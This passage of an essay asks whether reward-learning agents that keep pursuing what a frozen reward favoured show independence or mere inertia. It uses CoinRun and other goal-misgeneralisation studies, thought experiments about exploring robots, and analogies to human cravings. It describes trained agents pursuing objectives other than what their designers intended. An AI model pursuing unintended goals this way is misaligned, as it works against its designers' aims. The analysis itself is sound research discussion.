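Empty Rooms makes a better test, because the reward network's inputs include the task rewards the robot has received. Suppose each building now has two hidden goals, one worth 1 point as before and one worth 5, and reaching either ends the episode. The network was trained in buildings with a single goal and learned to stop rewarding exploration once the robot had found it. New robots should therefore settle for whichever goal they find first. If the two are equally easy to find, about half of the robots will keep going back to the 1-point goal. Over 190 remaining episodes, each of these robots would collect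 190 points but could have collected close to 950 by searching a little longer. A network trained in buildings with both goals should learn to reward that extra search.

This prediction could fail, since the network has never received a 5 as input and might respond to it strangely. The outcome would be even harder to predict if there were one hidden square and reaching it lost the robot a point. In the original training, reaching the goal always both earned a point and ended the episode, so the network may have learned to send robots back to where they scored or to where the episode ended. If it learned the second, robots would keep returning to a square that loses them points.

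### Evidence from goal misgeneralisation

Researchers have found this kind of ambiguity in ordinary trained policies. They use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. In the best-known example, from Langosco and colleagues (2022), an agent learned to play CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

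In another 2022 study, by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses.

The effect is well established in small agents like these, and the CoinRun example has become a common test for methods meant to prevent it. The effect depends heavily on the training data, since moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels makes the failure much less common. Its interpretation is less settled, because "it wants to reach the end of the level" and "it has a habit of running right" both describe the CoinRun agent fairly well.

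Unlike the freeze-and-change test, these studies carry over a finished policy rather than a reward rule, so the agent does not have to relearn its behaviour. They make it more plausible that a learned reward could keep favouring the wrong thing, but they don't show that new agents would learn to pursue that thing from a frozen reward.

### Independence or inertia

If the predictions are right and new agents keep pursuing what the old objective favoured, one could take this as a sign of independence. Evolution produced people's love of sex, but we don't think that love belongs to evolution, partly because people still enjoy sex when it has no effect on reproduction. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that the brain produces pleasure without first checking for reproductive results. A frozen reward is likewise computed without reference to the designer's current objective. If agents with reversed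 controls found new ways to reach the same outcome, as Zheng and colleagues' agents did, it would be hard to dismiss their behaviour as mere habit.

Persistence alone doesn't make a preference the agent's own, just as a satnav that still has last week's address in it doesn't have its own destination. In the bandit, the preference persists only because the experimenter froze the intrinsic rewards. If the outer loop ran again with a new policy and the new task reward, a single update would bring both intrinsic rewards back to almost exactly zero, and nothing in the agent would prevent it.

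People's cravings support this more sceptical reading. According to Prospect's *what drives the human*, a craving for fat and sugar helped people survive when food was scarce. The craving has outlasted those conditions, and now it often serves neither their genes nor their own goals. So persistence shows that a criterion no longer follows the process that shaped it, but not that it serves the agent. Someone who decides to eat less sugar acts more independently than someone who keeps eating it, even though the second person's behaviour is more persistent.

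A more informative test would therefore give the agent something to lose. Imagine a delivery robot with a frozen reward for exploring, in a new building so large that exploring it often drains the battery. If the robot learned only from that reward, it might learn to recharge, but it would treat its survival purely as a means to more exploring. If it could also curb its exploring because running flat was bad for it, the reward would be subject to a purpose of the robot's own. An engineer would probably have to build in the concern for the battery, and on Hamidi and Deacon's view a setpoint from an engineer is still borrowed. The synthetic bacterium suggests that the engineer's involvement need not matter if the robot depends on what it protects. However, a robot that someone can recharge after it runs flat has much less at stake than a bacterium.
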